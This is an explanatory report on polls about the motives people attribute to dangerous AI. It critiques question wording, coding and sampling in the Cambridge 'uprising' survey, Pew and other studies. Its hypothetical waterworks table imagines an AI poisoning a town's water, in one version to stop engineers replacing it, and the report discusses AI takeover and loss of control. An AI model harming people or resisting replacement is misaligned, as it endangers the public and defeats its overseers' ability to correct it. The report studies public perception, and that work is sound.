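# Survey evidence on the motives the public attributes to dangerous AI

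## What it means to ask the public about an AI's motives

Since at least 2014, pollsters and academics have asked people what they know, hope and fear about artificial intelligence (AI), a loose term for computer systems that can hold a conversation, recognise a face or carry out a task with little supervision. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law et al., 2025) describes a database of 1,872 survey items from 218 studies. It groups the research into six themes, none of them devoted to why an AI would do harm: awareness and knowledge, general attitudes, risks and benefits, regulation, particular applications, and differences between groups.

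An attributed motive is the reason a person believes an AI would have, or lack, for harming people. This belief is still worth measuring even if it is wrong about real machines. Measuring it is different from counting how many people fear AI, because someone can be frightened of AI with no idea what it would want, or have a firm idea of what it would want but not worry because they think the chance of harm is tiny.

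A September 2026 poll for the news outlet Politico provides detailed evidence on the first question but none on the second. The firm Public First questioned 2,064 US adults online between 13 and 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none, and that 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Donald Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk.

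The wording needs careful reading because "could" is weaker than "will" and respondents decide for themselves what "moderate" means. Titles such as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) go further than the wording does. It is reasonable to infer fear from the answer "almost certain", but much less so for the 26% who answered "moderate".

None of the answer options in Public First's question includes a reason, so a respondent who pictures a vengeful machine and one who pictures a terrorist using a chatbot can both choose "significant". Elsewhere in the poll, Public First did ask about the motives of AI leaders who warn of extinction. About half of respondents thought these leaders believe their own warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

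CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same week, came a little closer to asking about motives. It reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. "On their own" means without a human giving the order, but it doesn't specify whether the AI would hate people, want its freedom or be pursuing some other goal.

### Five motives, one scenario

Suppose a town has an AI system run its waterworks, including the pumps and the chlorine dose. One night the chlorine falls to almost nothing, and by the weekend several hundred people are ill. The five versions of this story below would look the same to an outside observer.

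| Attributed motive | Meaning | What happened at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Malice | The AI wants to hurt people. | The system lowered the dose because it wanted the townspeople to fall ill. |
| Rebellion | The AI turns on its makers to gain freedom or power, or out of resentment. | The system found out that engineers planned to replace it, and lowered the dose to force them to leave it in charge. |
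| Indifference | The AI pursues some other goal, and people come to harm as a by-product. | The council told the system to cut costs. Chlorine costs money, so the system used less of it. |
| Accident | The AI fails or errs, and no goal of its own plays a part. | A broken sensor showed too much chlorine, and the system corrected for it. |
| Misuse | People use AI to do harm, so the motive is human. | A former employee with a grudge logged in and ordered the system to lower the dose. |

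Some motives are hard to tell apart. Malice and rebellion differ in the machine's goal. In the first version, its goal is to make people ill. In the second, it makes them ill to force the engineers to drop their plan, and it would have left the chlorine alone if they had. A resentful machine is harder to classify because it might want both to hurt people and to stop the plan.

Indifference and accident are easier to confuse, because neither involves ill will. The cost-cutting system works perfectly, and no repair would have helped, because the danger comes from the goal the council gave it. In the sensor version, an engineer can end the danger by replacing a part. A respondent who says "the programmers will get it wrong" could have either case in mind.

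Two common phrases each fit several rows of the table. "Loss of control" means that humans can no longer direct or stop an AI, for whatever reason. The waterworks staff could be locked out in all five versions: by a machine that wants to finish the job, by one that wants to stay in charge, by one that treats their interference as an extra cost, by a frozen control panel, or by the former employee, who changed the passwords. Dreksler and colleagues cite a UK government survey from August and September 2023 in which 34% of adults picked humans losing control over AI as one of the greatest risks, from a list of nine where they could choose up to three. We can't tell from this answer what they thought would cause the loss of control.

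"Takeover" goes a step further, since the AI ends up in charge. The word probably suggests rebellion to most readers, but it also fits other motives. A malicious AI would want power as a means of doing harm, and a cost-cutting one might want it to stop humans from spending money on things like chlorine. A takeover can also be misuse, as when a dictator uses AI to seize a country. Accident fits the word least well, though people could hand over one decision after another until nobody can take them back, without any person or machine having planned it.

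### How answers become percentages

Researchers can generalise from a survey to a whole country only if the respondents resemble its population, or in other words form a "representative sample". Pew Research Center's *Assessing the accuracy of estimates for U.S. adults* (2023) describes the two main ways to recruit respondents. Organisers of probability-based panels draw people at random from a list that covers most of the population, such as home addresses, while pollsters assemble opt-in samples by various more convenient methods. Most surveys about AI use opt-in samples. Among the 112 studies that Dreksler and colleagues could classify, only 18% used probability samples, and 43% recruited online with no quotas or adjustments.

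The usual adjustment is weighting. If women make up half of a country's adults but only 40% of the respondents, the researcher counts each woman's answer as 1.25 answers and each man's as 0.83. Weighting can correct only for traits the researcher has measured. If people who join online panels are more at ease with computers than other people of the same age and education, weighting by age and education will not remove the difference, which could bias the results of a survey about AI.

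The margin of error is how far a result is likely to be from the true figure because the pollster questioned only some people. For a random sample of *n* people and a result near 50%, it is about 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), and 95 in 100 such samples should fall within that distance of the true figure. For 2,064 people the formula gives 2.2 percentage points, matching the margin The Express Tribune reports for the Politico poll. Subgroups have wider margins. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, gives a margin of 6.9 points for 200 people. Weighting usually widens the margin further, which the formula doesn't account for.

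All of this assumes random selection. AAPOR advises that the margin of sampling error does not apply to opt-in online surveys. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018) explains that for such samples the margin must rest on modelling assumptions, and Langer's *Opt-in Online Research* (2026) quotes an AAPOR statement that calls reporting a margin of sampling error for them "misleading". The 2.2-point margin is best read as a minimum. For questions about motive, bad wording is a bigger concern than sampling error, and the margin does not account for it.

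A survey question can be open, letting respondents answer in their own words, or closed, giving them a list of answers. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports a 2008 test in which 58% of voters picked the economy from a list as the issue that mattered most to them, but only 35% volunteered it without a list. Something similar seems to happen with AI. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024 to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and it estimates that 9% of Britons would name AI. When the polling company YouGov offered a list in 2023, about 17% picked AI. The surveys differ in date and method, so the gap is only suggestive. Rethink Priorities guesses that people may find the idea plausible only once somebody mentions it, or that they may already hold it but feel silly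 writing it down.

Another risk of closed questions is that some people agree with almost anything. The political scientists Hill and Roberts measured this in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023). They wrote each statement in two opposite versions, for instance that Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump and that he did not, and gave each respondent one at random. If nobody agreed out of habit, both versions would yield the same estimate of how many people hold the belief. Across six surveys in the United States and China, the two estimates differed for most pairs, and the habit of agreeing inflated estimates of false and conspiratorial beliefs by up to 50%. Hill and Roberts suspect that some people agree by default when they have never thought about the subject. They also point out that the rarer a belief is, the larger the share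 of "agree" answers that come from habit. They tested political rumours and facts, so the size of the effect for statements about AI is unknown, but "AI will come to hate us" seems unfamiliar enough to attract such answers.

However, it can be reasonable to agree with two statements that sound contrary. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it will have valuable ones. If the same people rated both statements, at least 21% agreed with both, and they may well be right. "Unintended" presumably means unintended by the people who build and use the AI, which would exclude misuse but leave the other four motives open.

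A closed question can also combine two motives. In September 2025, the Bullfinch Group polled 2,000 US adults for the advocacy group Demand Progress (*2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults*, 2025). It asked whether AI could be used in dangerous ways, "for instance" by developing weapons of mass destruction "or blackmailing users", and 63% said yes. Some of them may have been thinking of a human making weapons with AI, and others of a chatbot that threatens its own user, but a yes-or-no answer can't distinguish the two groups.

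Pew Research Center counters habitual agreement by making people choose between alternatives, a format called forced choice. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. A forced choice shows which worry is bigger, but a person who picks one answer may hold the other worry almost as strongly.

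A cross-tabulation is a table that shows how people who gave a particular answer to one survey question answered another. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, gives an example from a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in May and June 2026. In that poll, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Those totals alone show only that between 21% and 27% of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue. The cross-tabulation gives the actual figure, 25%. Researchers would need the same kind of table to learn whether people who imagine a malicious AI favour different laws from people who imagine a faulty one.

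Researchers count open answers by writing a list of categories and assigning each answer to one, which they call coding. Rethink Priorities had a language model sort the answers first, and people then checked its work. The AI category included any reference to "robots, AI, or artificial intelligence". That suits a study of which dangers come to mind, but "robots will rise up against us" and "a bug in some military AI" would count as the same answer, so readers can't tell from the published percentages what motives people attributed to AI.

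### Sorting "AI will take over"

Suppose a researcher wants to know what motives people attribute to AI, and codes their answers as malice, rebellion, indifference, accident or misuse. One respondent has written "AI will take over".

Nothing in the four words supports rebellion over the other categories, though a coder influenced by films may choose it. The respondent does not mention resentment or a wish for freedom, or make clear that anyone gets hurt. They may have been thinking of jobs, in which case none of the five categories applies.

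A follow-up such as "What would make it do that?" would let the coder classify the respondent's view. "It'll get sick of taking orders" belongs under rebellion, "it'll hate us" under malice, and "it'll have its own job to do and we'll be in the way" under indifference. "Some glitch, and then nobody can switch it off" is accident, and "whoever owns it will end up running everything" is misuse. Another natural reply, "because it'll be smarter than us", explains how an AI could take over but not why it would, so the coder needs another question.

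An interviewer can ask follow-up questions, but most surveys leave no room for them, and the methods textbook chapter *Surveys* treats this as a basic constraint on the format. An online questionnaire could include a second text box, but open answers take time and money to process. Rethink Priorities left even its single open question out of its larger regular survey for that reason. Without a follow-up, the motive in an answer like "AI will take over" should be coded as "unclear". A coder who counts every such answer as rebellion will report that the public expects a robot revolt, when the figure mostly reflects the coder's rule.

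Closed questions can also leave out motive. One statement in the Cambridge survey of hopes and fears is that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us, but it includes no reason for them to use that power against anyone.

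## The Cambridge survey of hopes and fears

That statement is one of eight that researchers from the University of Cambridge and the BBC showed to people in the UK, in a survey they published in 2019. The researchers call it the "uprising" narrative, and later work has kept the name. The name suggests a robot revolt, but the sentence respondents rated was about powerful computers. This mismatch comes from how the researchers built their list.

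### Where the eight narratives came from

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, surveys 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. It sorts the futures in them into four hopes, each with a matching fear. The hope of a much longer life (immortality) is paired with the fear of losing one's identity (inhumanity). The hope of a life free of work (ease) is paired with the fear of becoming redundant (obsolescence), and the hope that AI will fulfil one's desires (gratification) with the fear that people will no longer need each other (alienation). The hope of power over others (dominance) is paired with the fear that AI will turn on us (uprising).

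Cave and Dihal think that control links the hope and fear in each pair, most clearly in the case of dominance and uprising. In Greek legend, the bronze giant Talos patrolled the shores of Crete and threw stones at pirates. The Cretans could use its strength as long as they commanded it, but Talos could attack them too if they lost control of it.

Dihal gives a further reason in a lecture for Cambridge's Institute of Continuing Education. She argues that machines would need humanlike qualities to fulfil our hopes, and that those qualities would also let them choose not to. For example, a machine clever enough to guard a city without supervision may also be clever enough to want to do something else.

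A machine that chooses to disobey has a motive, and "rebellion" is a fair name for what it does. But the Cretans could also lose command of Talos because pirates had learned to give it orders or because something inside it broke, and dominance would still turn into danger. So the pairing left the question of motive open before anyone wrote a questionnaire.

The classic stories are more definite than the survey question, which doesn't mention rebellion, enslavement or destruction. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), which came out of workshops run jointly with the Cambridge centre, traces the theme to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and to *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's 1920 play, which introduced the word "robot". Čapek's robots rebel against their masters and destroy them, and the Terminator films and the television series *Westworld* retell the story.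 The report describes the corresponding fear as AI "enslaving or destroying humans".

### Who answered, and in what order

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports the answers of 1,078 people from an online panel that the market research agency GfK manages for the BBC. GfK had picked the panel's more than 20,000 members to match the UK population in geography and key demographics. Every member received an invitation, and about one in twenty completed the survey. The researchers then weighted the answers to match the country. Cave and colleagues give no date for the fieldwork.

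Respondents saw one question at a time, in a fixed order. After two questions about their devices and the role of technology in their lives, they said whether they had ever heard of AI. Of the 1,078 respondents, 85% had, 11% had not and 4% didn't know. Only those who had heard of AI, roughly 916 people, got further questions about it. They first described AI in their own words, as they would to a friend, and then read a definition of it as computer systems able to do tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising speech or translating.

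Respondents then saw the eight statements in random order. They said which ones they had come across in the media or in conversation, how concerned or excited each one made them, how likely they thought it was to come true, and whether they expected it to affect them personally in their lifetime.

Respondents answered the open question first, so they could not borrow from the eight statements when describing AI. Excluding people who had never heard of AI was also sensible, but it means the results can't be quoted directly as shares of the British public. If 44% of those asked recognised the uprising statement, that is about 37% of the full sample.

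The questions on emotion and likelihood each used a ten-point scale. For emotion, 1 meant concerned and 10 meant excited. Cave and colleagues counted scores of 1 to 3 as "concerned" and 8 to 10 as "excited", and they used the same cutoffs for likelihood. Anyone who gave a statement a 4 for emotion leaned towards concern but was not counted as "concerned".

### What the respondents thought of the eight narratives

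The table shortens most of the statements. All figures are percentages.

| Narrative | Statement, in brief | Recognised | Concerned | Excited | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Medicine improves so much that we could live forever | 19 | 21 | 25 | 19 | 28 |
| Inhumanity | Enhanced bodies make us more machine than human | 13 | 38 | 8 | 12 | 30 |
| Ease | Computers do more of our daily tasks | 53 | 13 | 29 | 48 | 5 |
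| Obsolescence | We over-rely on machines, which replace people in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55 | 51 | 8 | 35 | 12 |
| Gratification | AI becomes the perfect friend | 16 | 30 | 11 | 18 | 26 |
| Alienation | We come to prefer AI's company to people's | 20 | 51 | 8 | 18 | 25 |
| Dominance | Smarter weapons strengthen our military | 30 | 34 | 17 | 42 | 7 |
| Uprising | Computers become more powerful than us | 44 | 45 | 7 | 30 | 16 |

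Uprising was the third most familiar of the eight narratives, after the two about automation. It ranked third for concern, behind obsolescence and alienation, and fourth for likelihood. Between 20% and 23% of each age group expected it to affect them in their lifetime.

Uprising's third place for concern is less certain than it looks. Cave and colleagues also give the average score for each statement, rounded to a whole number. By this measure, uprising (3) ties with obsolescence (3) and worries people more than alienation (4). The rounding could hide or exaggerate a small difference, but the cut-offs clearly affect the order. An average of 3 also suggests that many of the people in the middle, about half of the total, gave scores of 4 or 5, just outside the "concerned" group.

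Cave and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with the comparison. They meant obsolescence to be mainly about work and alienation to be about relationships, but they accidentally mentioned relationships and socialising in the obsolescence statement too. A statement that lists several unwelcome changes will probably worry more people than one that lists a single change, and this may have helped obsolescence overtake uprising.

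More respondents answered "likely" than "unlikely" for four of the narratives: ease, dominance, obsolescence and uprising. The authors write that "most respondents" thought these four likely to come true, but in their table even ease reached only 48%, and uprising reached 30%. Over half of respondents gave uprising an answer in between, which is reasonable for a vague statement about the distant future.

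Cave and colleagues also see some support for their pairs, since people recognised the hope and the fear in each pair at similar rates. The rates were least similar for uprising and dominance, the pair relevant to this report, which differed by 14 percentage points. The gaps in the other pairs were 2, 4 and 6 points.

Their other evidence is that dominance, which they classed as a hope, concerned twice as many people as it excited. They suggest that respondents saw the same scenario behind the hopeful and fearful versions. But people can dislike smarter weapons without imagining that the weapons will turn on their owners, and the paper mentions that some respondents may not identify with "their" military. The paper doesn't report a cross-tabulation, which could show whether the same people worried about both statements.

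Men were more likely than women to recognise the uprising narrative (48% to 39%), and people in the higher social grades were more likely to recognise it than those in the lower ones (47% to 39%). The class difference surprised Cave and colleagues because British tabloids so often illustrate even harmless AI news with a picture of the Terminator. One possible explanation is that readers who know the Terminator well didn't recognise it in the sentence they were shown.

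### What the uprising statement leaves out

The full sentence is "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us." It doesn't mention revolt, hatred, intention or harm. Readers have to supply the rest, including what the computers do once they are more powerful.

Even "powerful" could mean several things. Computers have been better than people at calculating for decades, and someone thinking of that could rate the statement as very likely without expecting anything dramatic. Another respondent might picture computers commanding armies, or running so much of the economy that nobody dares to switch them off. "Us" could also mean either the human species or just ordinary people, as opposed to the companies that own the computers.

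Introducing the questions, Cave and colleagues describe uprising as AI-enabled power turning against the people who hold it. Respondents probably saw neither this description nor the label "uprising". Cave and colleagues explain that they let people decide for themselves whether each scenario was good or bad, which would have been difficult with that label attached. In the abstract, they more carefully describe it as "the idea that AI would become more powerful than humans".

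The results do show that many British people had come across that idea by 2019, and that over six times as many found it concerning as found it exciting. They evidently didn't think of powerful computers as just a faster version of what they had at home. They may have expected the computers to harm them, or simply disliked the thought of humans coming second.

But the 45% who were concerned can't be counted as people who expect AI to rebel, because any of the five motives in the waterworks example could explain their answer. The survey has no follow-up question to separate them by motive, and comparing uprising with the other seven narratives doesn't help, since none of those contains a hostile machine either.

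The likelihood figure is slightly more useful, because it puts a rough upper limit on how many respondents expected a successful machine revolt. Such a revolt would presumably require machines more powerful than us, so anyone who thinks it likely should also think the uprising statement is likely, and only 30% did. The share who expected a revolt was probably well below that, though we can't tell from the survey how far below. This assumes that respondents are consistent, which is a strong assumption. People sometimes find a detailed story more believable than the bare claim it depends on, so some respondents might have rated a vivid description of a robot revolt as likely even though they didn't rate the uprising statement that way.

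Recognition is even weaker evidence, because people can have heard that computers might become more powerful than us without believing it, let alone having a view about why a computer would use its power badly.

### What people wrote about AI

Respondents gave 622 answers when asked to describe AI to a friend. Cave and colleagues judged that 42% of these answers gave a plausible account of AI, because they mentioned computers doing things like learning, thinking or making decisions. The researchers had expected a lower percentage.

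A quarter of the answers, 156 in all, mentioned robots. The abstract says that 25% "thought it meant robots", which is a stronger claim, since someone can mention robots as one example of AI among others. The authors worry that people who imagine AI with a body will think of killer robots with guns and overlook problems such as biased algorithms. That may be right, but mentioning robots doesn't show what motive a respondent had in mind, since a robot could hurt someone out of hatred or because of a mechanical fault.

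Respondents were asked only what AI was, but about 12% of the answers included a hope or a fear, and 7.7% of respondents expressed some anxiety. Thirty-six of these answers were very short, such as "scary" or "creepy". Cave and colleagues conclude that a significant minority see AI as "inevitably or inherently bad". They read too much into a single word. People call motorways and surgery scary without thinking that either is inherently bad, and "scary" doesn't show what the writer thinks AI would do.

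One of the longer answers was that "we might lose control of our lives if AI takes over". Like the shorter "AI will take over", it should be coded as unclear.

Only 14 people mentioned fiction. Six named the film *AI: Artificial Intelligence*, two *The Terminator*, two *Star Trek*, and one each *I, Robot* and *Star Wars*. The authors rightly consider this group too small to support any conclusion about whether films shape the public's fears. The small number of mentions isn't evidence that films have no influence, since people can absorb an idea from a film without mentioning the film.

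Later in the survey, 62% of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and they explained why in their own words. One respondent complained that governments are too weak to rein in "the maniacs creating Artificial Intelligence". The question was about influence, so this answer can't be compared with the others, but the only state of mind the respondent criticises is that of the people who build AI.

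### Later versions, and a changed statement

Cave and colleagues warned against applying their results to other countries, because attitudes to AI vary between cultures and the eight narratives came from English-language Western works. They called for research elsewhere, and two teams have since used the narratives.

Sartori and Bocca (2022), in *Minding the gap(s)*, used all eight of the Cambridge survey's hopes and fears in a survey at the University of Bologna. They emailed all students and employees, and 5,391 people completed the questionnaire. They submitted the paper by June 2021. About 77% of the sample was under 30, and they caution that it does not represent Italy as a whole.

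In the more recent study, *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024) adapted four of the narratives to weapons: dominance, uprising, alienation and gratification. YouGov asked representative samples of just over 500 adults each in France, India, Japan and the United States about them in December 2022 and January 2023.

Neither team kept the British uprising statement.

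| Survey | What respondents read | Motive included |
|---|---|---|
| Cave and colleagues, UK | "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us" | None |
| Sartori and Bocca, Bologna | Computers could gain so much power and autonomy that they "no longer need human control" | None |
| Bode and colleagues, four countries | Weaponised and other AI could lead to a "malevolent super-intelligence" that exceeds humans in power and "overthrows its creators" | Malice and rebellion |

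The Bologna version adds autonomy, but a machine that no longer needs human control is different from one that refuses it. Few people mind that a thermostat works without human control, and some respondents seem to have read the statement in this harmless way. About 14% were excited by it, as were 27% of men who strongly favoured further development of AI. These students and staff probably liked the thought of computers that run themselves, rather than the thought of a revolt.

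Judging by the figures for men and women, about 86% of the Bologna sample were concerned about uprising. The UK figure was 45%, but the British researchers counted people in the middle of the scale as neither concerned nor excited, while the Italian percentages for concern and excitement add up to 100. Without the middle group, which leaves 52% of the UK sample, the share concerned rises from 45% to 87%. The people in the middle might have split differently if pressed, so the match may be a coincidence, but the difference between the surveys could come entirely from how the two teams counted. The four fears also ranked similarly, with alienation and obsolescence ahead of uprising, and inhumanity last.

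Sartori and Bocca write that three in ten Italian respondents thought an AI uprising plausible, but their table gives 29% of women and 18% of men, or about 24% overall. People with a degree in computing were less likely to expect an uprising (19%) than those with no background in the field (27%). The Italian question covered only the next 15 years, and its wording and sample differed from those of the British survey, so there is no way to tell whether Italians were more sceptical.

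Bode and colleagues came closest to presenting respondents with an actual uprising, but they didn't ask whether one was likely. They described the four narratives as types of story about AI in war, like those found in books, films and games, and asked people which ones they were familiar with. Dominance was the most familiar in all four countries, followed by alienation and uprising. They then asked which story had most influenced people's thinking. Uprising came second to dominance everywhere except Japan, where 34% of respondents said none of the stories had influenced them.

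Knowing a story about a malevolent machine is very different from believing in one, just as most people could recognise the plot of *Dracula* without believing in vampires. The new statement also combines malice with overthrow, so someone who knew stories about robots that revolt for their freedom, without any particular malice, had to decide whether those stories were close enough to count.

The survey then asked whether these stories had missed anything important. Respondents in all four countries, and especially in the United States, mentioned people who would use AI for bad purposes, often along with malfunctioning technology. Bode and colleagues call the bad uses "malice", but here they count as misuse because the ill will is human. They conclude that the Terminator image may have less influence than many assume.

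That may be so, but the question Bode and colleagues asked makes it hard to tell. They asked what the four stories left out, and one of the stories already included a malevolent machine. Respondents who feared such a machine had no reason to mention it again, while those worried about a dictator with AI weapons did. Bode and colleagues also analysed the answers qualitatively and don't report how many people mentioned misuse.

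Other researchers have borrowed the scheme without repeating the survey. *Public sentiments on the fourth industrial revolution* (2024), a study of Twitter posts, summarises the uprising narrative as fear of a machine uprising "and loss of human control". Bode and colleagues also list *Australian public understandings of artificial intelligence*, a survey of 2,019 adults, among the work that builds on the eight narratives. It examined their awareness of AI, what they thought it was, and how information affected their support for it.

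The label can also affect how researchers read what people write. One French respondent told Bode and colleagues that AI would surpass its creators, who would "no longer be masters of what they have created". The researchers place such fears with the uprising narrative, and quote the Royal Society's phrase about humanity's unnatural creations rising up against us. But the respondent didn't explain what the AI would do with its freedom or whether it had wanted to be free.

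## What people say when they answer in their own words

The French respondent had just read four stories about AI in war, which may have shaped the answer. Other researchers have asked people about the dangers of AI without showing them any stories. Their respondents had to think of a danger themselves, so the answers are better evidence of what people already had in mind. But researchers sort thousands of answers into a few dozen categories before reporting percentages, which removes most of what respondents wrote about an AI's motives.

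### How researchers code open answers

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They received 3,718 answers, which they analyse in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). One member of the team read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 codes. The team then revised the list and coded all the answers by hand, giving each up to three codes. The final list had 51 codes.

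Researchers use their judgement to choose the codes. O'Donovan and colleagues have four codes for using AI badly (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use), but only one that covers both alignment with human values and human control over AI. Worries about a machine with the wrong goal and about a machine nobody can switch off therefore get the same code.

People also skip open questions more often than closed ones. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* notes that picking an answer from a list is much easier and quicker. Pew's *Nonresponse rates on open-ended survey questions vary by demographic group, other factors* adds that answer quality varies widely. Someone with a detailed chain of events in mind may type only three words.

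When a survey question asks for one main worry, the answers leave out respondents' other worries. A mother who thinks AI might one day turn on humanity may still write about her son's homework because she sees it every evening, and the researchers coding the answers will count hers under education.

### Why Americans rate AI's risks as high

Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, surveyed 5,023 US adults between 9 and 15 June 2025, using a panel recruited from random samples of home addresses. Of all respondents, 57% rated the risks of AI for society as a whole as high or very high, 26% as medium, and 6% as low or very low.

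Pew Research Center (2025) ran the survey and has published the exact questions and the full list of codes. Pew randomly selected half of the 5,023 respondents and asked the 1,515 of them who had rated the risks as high or very high an open question about the main reason for their rating. The table gives the most relevant codes, and some answers received more than one code.

| Main reason | % of those who rated the risks high | % of all adults (approx.) |
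|---|---|---|
| AI erodes human abilities and connections | 27 | 15 |
| AI makes information less accurate | 18 | 10 |
| *of which* AI mistakes | 3 | 2 |
| Human control of AI | 17 | 10 |
| *of which* "AI taking over" | 9 | 5 |
| *of which* "No control over AI" | 8 | 5 |
| People will use AI for bad purposes | 11 | 6 |
| Job loss | 9 | 5 |
| No answer | 16 | 9 |

The last column shows each figure multiplied by 0.57. For control, 0.17 × 0.57 is about 0.10, so roughly one US adult in ten both rated the risks as high and gave human control as a main reason. The share who worry about control at all must be larger, since people who rated the risks as medium were not asked the question.

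Open answers can miss many of the people who share a worry. In the same survey, 51% of adults were extremely or very concerned that AI would make people worse at doing things on their own, but only about 15% wrote about AI weakening people's abilities or connections when asked to give a main reason. The ratio may differ for other worries, but the 5% who wrote about AI taking over are probably a small part of those who would express that worry if asked directly.

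Earlier questions may also have influenced the answers. In the published questionnaire, the item about doing things on one's own comes just before the ratings of benefits and risks, and the most common reason respondents then gave was the erosion of people's abilities. A little earlier, they had answered two questions about how much control they have over AI in their own lives.

An answer about a hostile machine would most likely be placed in the "human control" category, but neither of the category's two codes includes a motive. The one answer Kennedy and colleagues quote from it doesn't give a motive either. A man in his sixties wrote that "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI", and that the technology would outpace our ability to anticipate its outcomes, both good and bad. He blames slow institutions, and his answer would make sense even if every AI did exactly what its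 owner wanted.

Another quoted answer shows that the phrase "taking over" is ambiguous. A teacher listed curiosity, creativity and other human traits that she believes AI is "slowly taking over from us". Kennedy and colleagues sensibly treat this as a worry about eroded abilities. If she had expressed the same worry by typing only "AI taking over", a coder would probably have put her answer in the human control category.

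Misuse is much easier to recognise. One man in his forties worried about criminals who fake other people's faces and voices, so the ill will he described is clearly human. Slightly more people wrote about bad purposes (11%) than about AI taking over (9%), but with 1,515 respondents the difference could be due to chance.

In 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, Pew Research Center asked people what concerned them most about AI. Those who were more concerned than excited mentioned jobs, privacy, misuse, over-reliance and the loss of human connection. Some also said AI might surpass human skills, again without mentioning a motive.

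### AI as a cause of human extinction

A question about extinction excludes many everyday worries, such as those about homework. In the British survey by Rethink Priorities, 9% named AI as one of three likely causes of extinction. Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%) and pandemics (37%). Asteroids and other cosmic events (25%) also came well ahead of AI.

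Respondents could name only three dangers, so each one they named left less room for others. Voters for the right-wing party Reform UK tended to be the most likely to name AI, which surprised Rethink Priorities because the party's manifesto did not mention it. One explanation Rethink Priorities offers is that fewer of these voters named climate change, which left room for a less obvious answer. The share of people who name AI could rise in the same way if another danger faded from the news, even if nobody became more worried about AI.

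People who leave AI off their list may still take the risk seriously. In an earlier survey, Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction before 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. Some respondents were surely guessing, but people seem much more likely to give extinction from AI a sizeable probability when asked about it than to name it unprompted.

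The Existential Risk Observatory, which tracks public awareness of such risks, has asked Americans nearly the same question five times. It recruits 300 people through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific and counts everyone who names AI, robots or computers. The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. Rethink Priorities also cites an Observatory figure of about 11% for the Netherlands.

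With samples of 300, the step from 12% to 15% could easily be chance, but the rise from 7% to 34% is much too large to be. The level is less certain than the trend because the samples are opt-in. Otto, in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, calls the method rough and doesn't consider the 24% very meaningful by itself. "Aware" in that title is also too strong, because someone can know all the arguments about extinction from AI and still rank it fourth.

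The Observatory suspects that faster progress in AI and the "rogue AI summer" of 2026, with its heavy media coverage, caused the latest increase. General concern had hardly changed by late June 2026, when Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 50% a year earlier. If news about rogue systems did cause the increase, people who named AI in 2026 may have pictured something quite different from those who named it in 2022. The counting rule, like the one Rethink Priorities used, can't detect such a change.

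Rethink Priorities has one category for pandemics and another for man-made pandemics, which covers experiments and bioterrorism. It could have split AI similarly, into AI that people use as a weapon and AI that acts by itself. But only about 130 respondents named AI, and many of them probably wrote little more than "AI".

### What AI researchers worry about

O'Donovan and colleagues sent their survey to 99,516 people who had written papers on AI or related subjects, and 4,260 of them, from 92 countries, gave usable responses. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). "Alignment and control" reached 4.0% and "existential risk" 3.4%.

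The paper's summary highlights that only 3% of researchers put existential risk first. This figure depends heavily on how the team categorized the answers, because similar worries also appear under "alignment and control", "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). The four categories together could cover up to 10.4% of the answers, or fewer if the team put some answers in more than one of them. That is still a minority, but it could be three times the figure in the summary.

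One researcher explicitly said they were not worried about a "gone-rogue AI itself", such as HAL 9000 or Skynet, the murderous computers in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Terminator* films. They worried about how people use much less intelligent AI for their own benefit. O'Donovan and colleagues reasonably give this as an example of malicious use, but the percentages don't show how many other respondents considered a machine revolt and dismissed it.

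The "misuse" code covers any incorrect or inappropriate use of AI, so it includes a doctor who trusts a chatbot too much as well as a fraudster. Yet the example given for it is an answer about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which suggests ill will. Readers therefore can't simply add the 9.9% for misuse to the 10.6% for malicious use to find out how many researchers worry about people using AI to do harm.

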